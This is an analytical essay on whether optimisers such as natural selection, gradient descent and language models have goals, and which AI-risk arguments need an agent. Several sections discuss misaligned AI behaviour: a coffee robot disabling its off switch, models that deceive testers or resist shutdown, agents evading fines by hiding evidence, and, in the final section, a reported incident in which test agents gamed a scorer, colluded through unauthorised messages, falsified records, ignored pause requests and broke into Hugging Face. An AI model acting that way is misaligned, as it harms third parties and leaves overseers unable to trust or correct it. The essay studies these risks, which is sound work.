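| Defence of its goal | None | None, though traders may defend rules that suit them | None | Likely if it has a model of itself |
| Moral standing | None | Only that of the people in it | None | Uncertain, especially if it isn't conscious |

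## Does the product of an optimiser share its goal?

Natural selection has no preferences and can't plan, but it produced people, who have preferences and make plans. Animals that liked ripe fruit ate better than their neighbours and left more young that also liked it. Over many generations, this process produced animals that wanted fruit.

What these animals want may differ from what selection favoured. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides say we should think of organisms as executing adaptations, the traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than as maximising their fitness. Yudkowsky takes up this claim in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the foods they most needed, but in rich countries today it leads them to overeat. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody whose goal was to spread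 their genes would eat a biscuit unless they were starving. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds maximised fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't change shape when it meets a flat-head screw. The screwdriver's purpose existed only in its designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer; humans inherited them from a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children.

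A chess program also merely executes instructions, yet we say that it tries to win, and its scoring code does let it find a good move in a position that nobody foresaw. People are equally flexible about how they get chocolate, but much less flexible about whether they like it. Biologists can often predict an animal's behaviour by treating the animal as a maximiser of inclusive fitness (Okasha's type 1 thinking), but this works best in surroundings like those in which its traits evolved.

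### Why selection didn't make people want fitness

An animal that cared only about spreading its genes could in principle do without hunger, since it would eat if it knew that starving animals don't reproduce. It would also stop eating sugar once sugar became harmful. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection produced no such animal.

Part of his answer is that inclusive fitness is a difficult idea, which nobody had before the twentieth century. By Yudkowsky's figure, a chimpanzee shares 95% of your genes, but helping it does nothing for your inclusive fitness, because relatedness is measured by the variations that distinguish you from other people. Your sister counts as one-half related to you because she has a 50% chance of sharing any such variation.

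The rest of his answer is that animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about next year. Eating fruit in autumn helps an animal to store fat, survive the winter and have young the following summer. An early brain could not work that out, but it could learn to eat more of whatever had just tasted sweet. Selection therefore favoured brains that rewarded things which came soon after an action and usually led to reproduction later. When our ancestors evolved the ability to plan, they used it to get the same rewards. This was a much smaller change than replacing all the rewards with one abstract goal.

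Sex is pleasant because ancestors who enjoyed it left more offspring, and it stays pleasant when people use contraception. Yudkowsky says selection's single criterion, reproductive fitness, broke up into "a thousand shards of desire".

### Are people misaligned with evolution?

In AI safety, a system is *aligned* if it pursues what its makers intended. Nate Soares has warned that training an AI to do one thing might produce a system that pursues another as soon as it is capable enough. He compares this to human evolution, in which selection favoured inclusive fitness in apes, but their descendants invented condoms once they could reason well.

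Jacob Cannell draws the opposite lesson in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He takes evolution's utility function to be something like the number of copies of a species' genes. By that measure, he says, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped having children, but nobody has found any. Cannell isn't worried by people who choose to have no children, because he cares about the total, and in many species most individuals leave no offspring.

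Cannell's critics reply that selection doesn't favour large totals. Suppose carriers of gene A always leave 5% more young than non-carriers, but the gene also harms the whole species, so that once every animal has it, they all leave 20% fewer young. The gene still takes over, for the same reason that defectors did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the animals were just replacing themselves before, each generation is now 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times the size of the last, and the species is heading for extinction. Cannell answers that species without such genes outlast species with them. This does happen, but most of the selection that shaped people took place within the species, between people with different genes.

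*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between Cannell and a writer called TekhneMakre, discusses what people are trying to do. Very few men are eager to donate sperm, though it would be an easy way to spread their genes. Many couples who could raise more children take care not to. Cannell points to men who go to great lengths, sometimes committing crimes, to father children by donation. TekhneMakre accepts these examples but thinks they are rare. He also argues that the size of the human population is poor evidence of what people want, because almost any goal would have led people to develop technology, which makes them powerful and, for now, more numerous.

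Kaj Sotala has challenged both sides' assumption that fitness was the target. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. The colour gene has a light allele and a dark one, and he starts with 36 moths that have two light alleles, 48 that have one of each, and 16 that have two dark ones. All of the first group look light enough to breed, as do 75% of the second and 50% of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the 120 light alleles become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600. The light allele's fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and the dark allele's is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5.

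In Sotala's example, he is breeding moths for lightness, and the fitnesses of the alleles measure how strongly he favours it, so it would be odd to say that he is breeding for fitness. If he bred for darkness instead, the dark allele would have the higher fitness. The calculation is the same if the selection comes from birds eating the moths they can see. Sotala concludes that selection favoured particular traits in people, such as enjoying sex, wanting children and looking after them, and that people still want these things. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who need the labour. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained on a steady target would go on pursuing it.

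Sotala seems right about fitness, and his argument fits the earlier finding that selection has no fixed standard for comparing distant futures. But we still have to say which traits selection favoured. People who eat too much chocolate are doing what selection favoured if that was liking sweet food, but not if it was getting enough energy to survive the winter. Both descriptions fit everything our ancestors did, and nothing about the process makes one of them the correct one. The target of training may not be fixed either, because what earns a reward often depends on what the system and others around it are doing.

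By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer says that people are misaligned with evolution, because he no longer thinks evolution has an agent's kind of utility function, one that ranks long-run futures. He separates two relationships. In *values-misalignment*, one agent makes another that thwarts the first agent's goals. In *selection-misalignment*, a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that tries to achieve another. Evolution can't be a party to values-misalignment, but people are a clear case of selection-misalignment. Soares's warning depends only on selection-misalignment, so it still stands even if evolution has no goals. Whether it applies to AI depends on how similar training is to selection.

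### Gradient descent and the objective it follows

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and may have many billions of them. Developers usually adjust the parameters by some form of *gradient descent*:

1. Run the network on some examples.
2. Calculate the *loss*, a number that measures how bad its answers are. If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 25%, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69.
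3. Work out how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a small change to each parameter. These slopes together make up the *gradient*.
4. Change each parameter by its slope times a small *step size*, h, in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat, often millions of times.

The square-root program from earlier did the same with a single parameter. Gradient descent is indifferent, like natural selection. It does not compare possible futures, predict what the finished model will do, or resist being stopped. Unlike selection, it has an objective that somebody wrote down.

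Even so, its path fits a slightly different objective better. Imagine a point that slides smoothly down the loss, always in the steepest direction. Gradient descent instead measures the slope, takes a straight step and measures again, so it drifts away from the smooth path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that it stays closer to the smooth path down a modified loss:

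modified loss = E + (h/4) × |∇E|²

where E is the written loss and |∇E|² is the sum of the squares of all the slopes.

The reason is easiest to see with one parameter, x. Write E′ for the slope and E″ for the rate at which the slope changes. In a time h, a point sliding down E gets to approximately

x − hE′ + (h²/2)E′E″

whereas a step of gradient descent goes to x − hE′. To make the sliding point land in the same place, we have to cancel the last term. If we add hF to the loss, for some function F, the point moves by a further −h²F′. This cancels the term when F′ = ½E′E″. Since the slope of (E′)² is 2E′E″, F must be ¼(E′)², which gives Barrett and Dherin's formula.

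For example, suppose the loss is x²/2, the step size is 0.1 and x starts at 1. One step of gradient descent moves x to 0.9. Moving continuously down the written loss for a time of 0.1 brings x to 0.9048, and moving down the modified loss for the same time brings it to 0.9003.

The extra term penalises steep places. It is zero wherever the slope is zero, so both losses have the same lowest points, but it can affect which of them gradient descent reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. Suppose the right output for an input of 1 is 1, so that the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. Any pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. From a = 3 and b = 0, tiny steps lead to a ≈ 3.02 and b ≈ 0.33. Steps of size 0.2 lead to a ≈ 2.87 and b ≈ 0.35, where the sides of the valley are less steep. (Their steepness depends on a² + b², which is about 9.2 at the first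 point and 8.4 at the second.)

Barrett and Dherin derive their result for moderate step sizes and training that uses all the examples at every step. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) covers the more common case, in which each step uses a random batch of examples. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the method to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the size of its steps.

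Nobody writes the extra term into the code. As *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, each gradient descent update exactly matches the downhill step computed from the written loss. The modified loss appears only when we compare the steps with a smooth path. So the written loss is an objective in roughly the mechanistic sense, since the program contains it and uses its slopes to compute each step. The modified loss is an objective in the predictive sense, because assuming it lets us predict more accurately where training will go.

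### What a low loss leaves open

Suppose we train a robot to leave mazes, and every exit in training has a green door. A robot that heads for exits and a robot that heads for green doors get the same loss, so training doesn't favour either. They behave differently only when green doors and exits are in different places, such as when a cupboard has a green door. In the example with a and b, it hardly matters which solution training finds, because all of them give the same answer to every input, but large networks can agree on all the training examples and disagree on other inputs.

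A trained model might also have no goal. A model that predicts text well has learned how people write when they want things, but this doesn't mean it wants any of them. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so however low it is, we can't infer from it whether the model pursues the written objective, something that correlated with that objective in training, or nothing.

Selection left the same gap between fitness and a taste for sugar, but training may be better placed to close it. Carlsmith gives one reason in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Selection couldn't have made people want inclusive fitness, because their brains had no such concept. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it has to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness before the training that is supposed to make it honest and helpful.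 Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can understand an idea without caring about it, but understanding makes the model's motives more likely to involve that idea. Yudkowsky's own explanation of why people use contraception supports this, since it relies on how late the concept of fitness arrived.

Carlsmith also thinks people read the evidence unevenly. They treat a model's strange behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as a sign that it is easy. When models have deceived people or resisted being switched off, he says, they have mostly done so for goals we can understand, such as finishing the task. He wrote this shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, which makes language models, and before the incidents of 2026 discussed in the next section. He still finds it plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange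 if we understood them.

Quintin Pope points out another difference between natural selection and gradient descent in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of genes for the next generation. Selection shapes what an animal finds rewarding, and the animal learns the rest. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters that hold what the model has learned. A developer who sees a model heading for green doors can therefore add a maze with a green cupboard and train it again, though this helps only with mistakes that somebody notices.

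### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a utility function fits the choices that language models make. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. For each pair, the model had to answer only "A" or "B" to say which state of the world it preferred. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to account for models that favour whichever option comes first.

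Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. For each outcome x, the range is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model should then choose x over y with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time. They fitted the means and variances to some of the choices and tested them on others.

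The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle of preferences, compared with 25% for random choices. Large models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its prizes, as expected utility requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

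Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though it may deny this when asked directly. Larger models also ranked futures lower if their own values had changed a great deal, although the researchers say this doesn't show that the models resist such changes. No developer wrote an exchange rate for lives into a loss function. Large models have similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is overlap in the models' training text.

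These results support a utility function in the predictive sense, at least for this kind of question. They are weaker evidence of completeness, because the instructions don't allow the answer "neither". Thornley's woman with the egg and the wedding album would also have to answer A or B. As for the mechanistic sense, Mazeika and colleagues could estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it to choose.

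*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The paper then used these rankings in experiments on behaviour and reported a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour. If a model ranks one country above another but doesn't work harder when the higher-ranked country stands to benefit, the ranking describes little more than its answers to a questionnaire.

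Other work tests whether models' answers are consistent. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with the choices they make when the same problem is worded differently. One variant changes "100 people are saved" to a statement about deaths, a change known to affect people's choices as well. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that the numerical values models assign to things could not all come from one stable utility function measured in dollars. But the models were estimating what a person would want from that person's own description, so the result concerns the models' judgement more than their preferences.

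Models can make inconsistent choices even without rewording. Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time and coffee over water 90% of the time. If it had one ranking, and the same kind of random noise affected every option, it would choose tea over water at least 90% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. It concluded that a mixture of several rankings predicts the choices better than one ranking with noise.

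The two sets of results are compatible. A model that chooses tea over water only 70% of the time breaks the rule, but a single ranking still predicts which drink it chooses more often, and Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy test checks only that. Their formula also lets some outcomes be noisier than others, which could account for some of the violations. A language model may therefore resemble Wentworth's committee, with several rankings that agree on most questions. The evidence for a single utility function would be stronger if the same function predicted a model's choices in quite different tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up such a comparison between fifteen economic choice tasks and the preferences models reveal in strategic games.

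### Wrong goals or noise?

A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into *bias*, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much the results scatter:

error = bias² + variance

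They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about topics such as being switched off.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This could be because they reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although they were about equally accurate.

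The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser by predicting each step of a program that was minimising a simple function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn where the minimum was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

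Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world can't usually do this, because it can't undo an attempt and start again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The measure doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion. In the programming tasks, a model's code either passes or fails each test. If it passes a given test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence on that test is the variance divided by the error, which is p. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9, whether its failures are honest mistakes or sabotage. An agent that pursued a wrong goal only when it expected not to be caught would look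 incoherent.

The comparison between longer and shorter attempts is still informative. A model that always passes one test and never passes another has an incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an incoherence of 0.5. Longer attempts look more like the second case. But scattered results can have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the incoherence score hides at least three, each of which needs a different remedy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one, and that the Hot Mess paper switches between them.

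Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: how far the model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, because these had clear right answers. But they worry that when developers specify the wrong objective, the second part will come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. The model would then fail because it shares the objective of the process that trained it.

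## Which arguments about danger from AI need an agent?

The best-known argument that advanced AI would be dangerous starts from the observation that very different goals call for some of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody deliberately built them not to. Bostrom called this overlap in means *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His list of means that would serve almost any final goal includes staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gathering resources.

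Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch off a robot on its way to fetch coffee. If nobody does, it delivers the coffee 95% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. If the robot first disables its off switch, nobody can stop it, but the delay lowers its chance of success to 90%. A robot that cares only about delivering coffee will therefore disable the switch, and so will one that cares only about delivering tea, because its chances of success are the same.

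A choice between two paths shows why the argument covers "almost any" goal. The left path leads to one end state and the right path to three, so if we give the four end states random utilities, the best one is on the right three times out of four. Money, electricity and staying switched on are like the right-hand path because they keep more end states within reach. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

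The counting argument for resource-seeking works only if utility depends on end states. If utility may depend on whole histories, we can write down as many utility functions as we like that favour "turn left and stop". A trivial utility function, like the one we can give a rock, is therefore no reason to expect resource-seeking.

### The step that needs foresight

The argument has three steps:

1. The system ranks some outcomes above others.
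2. It predicts that having resources, or staying switched on, would make a highly ranked outcome more likely.
3. It acquires resources, or protects itself, because of that prediction.

A utility function in the descriptive sense provides at most the first step. We can describe a ball in a valley with a utility function that ranks low places above high ones, but the ball predicts nothing.

Natural selection also fails at the second step, because it can't look ahead. Squirrels bury nuts only because squirrels that buried them survived earlier winters. So selection can produce animals that seek food and safety without itself seeking either.

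It is less clear whether the predictive sense is enough. The part of AlphaGo that suggests moves is easier to predict if we assume that it wants to win, but that is no reason to expect it to try to take over more computers, because we know only that the assumption helps predict moves on a Go board. If assuming a goal also predicted what a system did when it came across money, passwords or its own off switch, we would have good reason to expect resource-seeking, whatever was going on inside the system. Without such evidence, the argument needs a demanding version of the mechanistic sense, in which the system plans with a model of the world that includes resources and itself.

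Strategic deception also requires a model of the overseer. Suppose a developer retrains any machine that misbehaves in tests. To behave well only for the tests, a machine has to recognise when it is being tested, predict what the developer will do with the result, and prefer the future in which it passes. Such a machine could change its behaviour as soon as the developer stopped watching.

A system can mislead people without being an agent. If people reward answers that sound right, training will produce a system that sounds right even when it is wrong. That system needn't know that anybody is grading it. Better graders may be enough to correct it, but a system that understands the grading may find a way round them too.

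### Harm that nobody plans

Other arguments need only a process that reliably pushes some quantity up or down. The simplest is about over-optimising a *proxy*, something we measure because it usually goes along with what we want.

Poultry breeders want flocks that lay many eggs in shared cages, but if they breed from the individual hens that lay most, they may be choosing bullies. Suppose bullying lets a hen lay 20 more eggs a year and makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 5 fewer. She will have the best record in her cage, so the breeder keeps her daughters. Once all nine hens in a cage are bullies, each gains 20 eggs and loses 8 × 5 = 40, so every hen lays 20 fewer than if none of them bullied. The geneticist William Muir instead kept related hens together and chose or rejected each group as a whole. He reported in 1996 that yearly deaths in the shared cages had fallen from 68% to about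 9% within a few generations.

This argument needs a measured quantity that goes up and something we care about that the measurement leaves out. It doesn't matter whether anything wants the measured quantity, so the descriptive sense of "utility function" is enough. But the conclusion is also weaker, because nothing in the breeding process tried to restore the old rule when Muir changed it.

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the essayist Scott Alexander describes a similar trap in which everyone involved can see what is happening. He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who turns his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution,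 so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to turn theirs off, and they all end up with nothing.

Alexander calls the force behind such traps Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Moloch isn't an agent, though the farmers are. All thousand farmers prefer a clean lake but end up with a dirty one, for the same reason that cooperators die out in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alexander fears that strong enough competition will make people give up everything they value that doesn't help them compete.

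The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). In one of his stories, companies use AI to automate their management, and those that automate most outcompete the rest. They come to trade materials and machines mainly with each other, until people can no longer tell whether this loop of production benefits them. The loop eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. Critch calls it *robust* because removing one company wouldn't stop it, and *agent-agnostic* because it doesn't matter who fills each role.

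Even if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, no owner would have much reason to be the only one to tell it to stop before they ran out of water. Each is in the fish farmer's position, since stopping one company would save very little water and give its business to a rival. The owners would need an agreement, which AI systems that served them well could help them negotiate and enforce. The danger therefore depends partly on whether AI eases agreement more quickly than it intensifies competition.

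*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason why agreements might also become harder. States, economies and cultures serve people partly because they have always needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part. If AI takes over those roles, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. A government that gets 70% of its revenue from taxing wages has to worry about strikes and emigration. If it gets 5% from wages and most of the rest from automated companies, it has more reason to worry about the companies, which may then use their influence to get laws that suit them. People would lose the means to correct the system while it was coming to serve them less.

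How likely this is depends on how completely AI replaces human work and on whether people use their votes while voting still has an effect. It doesn't depend on whether the economy has a utility function in more than a descriptive sense.

### Would competition breed selfish machines?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, combines the two kinds of argument. He claims that competition between companies and between armies, an indifferent process, will produce agents that deceive people and seek power. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and people copy the most useful ones.

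Hendrycks describes a hypothetical in which companies give their AI agents goals along with restrictions such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker rule can do everything the others can and a little more, so on average they do better.

An invented example shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose a law-abiding agent earns £100 a week. A rival earns £105 by also breaking the law when it seems safe, but has a 1% chance each week of a £200 fine, so it averages £103. If companies copy agents in proportion to what the agents earn, and the two kinds start out equally common, then by the selection equation lawbreakers will be ten times as common as law-abiding agents after 78 weeks. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could be far shorter than a week, with perhaps several in a few minutes. He also thinks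 it won't help much if some developers build altruistic systems, because less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

The word "selfish" covers two claims here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, uses it for traits that expand the influence of AIs at people's expense. By this definition, an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs has behaved selfishly if the new ones happen to be harder for people to interpret, whatever the first AI was trying to do. Competition could spread such traits without any agent wanting influence. But later in Hendrycks's story, AI agents persuade their overseers never to switch them off, which requires a planner, and evidence that a trait spreads is not evidence that anything is planning to spread it.

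In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Hendrycks's three conditions. They object that the conditions are so minimal that dog breeding meets them too. Most dogs are friendly because breeders didn't let aggressive ones reproduce. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but when people do the selecting, the result depends on what they want. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the minimal conditions to show that selection applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

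Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated in the biological sense, meaning that people control their reproduction. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. AI development also differs from evolution because companies borrow each other's ideas, so lineages mix, and designers can make large changes on purpose. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

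They also deny that competition has to make products dangerous. Flying became much safer in a competitive market because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry (2025) says that even hostile states would have no use for weapons that turned on their makers.

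These examples show that competition needn't lead to selfishness, but they depend on conditions that AI may not meet. Airline passengers bear much of the risk themselves and hear about crashes. But the buyer of an AI agent may never learn that it broke into somebody else's computer, and the computer's owner suffers the damage.

Breeders also have to rely on what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", which counts against their own reassurance. A breeder can remove dogs that bite, but not dogs that would bite only when the breeder was out of sight. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding inheritance, though they admit the results included poisonous potatoes. They also say a machine that hides its selfishness would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain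 where the selfishness came from.

This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but deception doesn't have to begin with selfishness. Instrumental convergence implies that a machine with any goal its developers would remove has a reason to hide that goal. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this argument out of their paper, so they rule out only one way a machine could come to seek power.

Another reply, drawn from Hendrycks's own paper, is that people may stop guiding the selection. In his story, overseers check their agents' work carefully at first. After months without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money, and companies that keep them fall behind. Domestication could weaken without anybody deciding to end it. Boudry and Friederich agree that if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision, selfish ones could evolve and would be very dangerous. They think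 highly intelligent systems might then plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, but that seems no reassurance to anyone whose interests the plan left out.

### Remedies for agents and for processes

If the danger comes from an agent, we can try to change its goals, limit what it can do, or offer it something in return for cooperation. We can't do any of these with Moloch. The fish farmers can't retrain the lake or make a deal with it, but a $400 monthly fine for running a farm without a filter would make turning the filter off a bad idea for all of them. They could also agree to install filters and pay an inspector. In the case of Muir's hens, changing the breeding rule was enough.

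A fine can work on both blind competition and agents that plan, but differently. In the example of the lawbreaking agents, raising the fine from £200 to £600 lowers their average from £103 to £99, so the law-abiding agents now spread. But a lawbreaker that can plan may spend £1 a week on hiding the evidence. If that cuts its chance of a fine to 0.1%, it averages £105 − £1 − £0.60 = £103.40, which is more than before the fine rose. Blind competition could produce the same result, but only after some agent happened to hide the evidence and other companies copied it.

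People who look for someone to blame for a process waste their effort and may punish someone for what anybody in the same position would have done. If the farmers drive out the first man to turn off his filter, everyone may believe that the problem is solved, but whoever buys his farm will have the same incentive to turn the filter off.

The opposite mistake is to treat a planner as an accident. After an accident, engineers find the fault and repair it, and they can usually assume that nothing will look for a way round the repair. A planner will look for one, and repairing one fault at a time shows it which approaches the engineers have noticed. This is probably the more dangerous mistake, because a capable planner may use the delay to put itself beyond correction, whereas the farmers can realise late that they need a fine and still have the lake.

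### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to find out why. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

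OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skills. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program to get a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

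They hoped to find out more about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR had AI analysts examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60%, understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive. METR's investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

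OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. Agents that already had a flag could have submitted it and passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

This mistake is among the best evidence that the agents really were agents. Von Bülow argued that we never need a false belief to explain why natural selection favoured a trait. But we can explain why these agents went on only by citing their false belief about the scorer, because the real scorer gave them no reason to.

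The agents also weighed options by their expected results. One agent had prepared to interfere with the scoring of its own task, but dropped the plan after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin the task in more than 20%. Its behaviour matched its written reasoning, though such reasoning may not be what drives an agent's behaviour.

The agents sought resources much as instrumental convergence predicts. Of the 100 that METR's analysts examined, 66 showed an interest in obtaining shared computing facilities or login details, often with only a vague idea of how they would use them. They showed much less concern for survival. Several took risks that would probably end their own runs to gather information for the others. One with plenty of its budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Such behaviour hardly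 fits the selfish machine of Hendrycks's story, although the group was certainly expanding its influence at people's expense.

Some agents were also deceptive, mostly toward the scorer. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in falsifying the account of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, but it relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models to search the records and couldn't rule out having missed something.

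Nearly all of this concerns passing a test or helping other agents to pass it, and none of it suggests a long-term goal like making paperclips. The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT.

The 700 agents did not act as one. They got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause. One agent noted that Hugging Face was outside its task and stopped, but continued after another posted a message telling it to go ahead. A few refused to take part. When one agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed it, and the first obeyed. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent, which handed out work to many others but was not a main coordinator of the attack.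 If somebody had removed either of these two, the rest would probably have carried on, as the companies do in Critch's loop.

We also have to explain why the agents were willing to do this. OpenAI reports that during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system, and that training then reinforced the habit. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages, probably because OpenAI had trained models to work together on other tasks. METR didn't investigate the training, so OpenAI is our only source for this.

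If OpenAI is right, its findings are a better reply to Boudry and Friederich than anything in Hendrycks's paper. People controlled every stage of these models' reproduction, and the selection still strengthened a trait that nobody wanted, because the reward measured whether the agents completed their tasks, not how they did it. The case is closer to the story of the hens than to Hendrycks's argument, and it doesn't vindicate him, since the trait spread through flawed rewards inside one company and wasn't selfishness.

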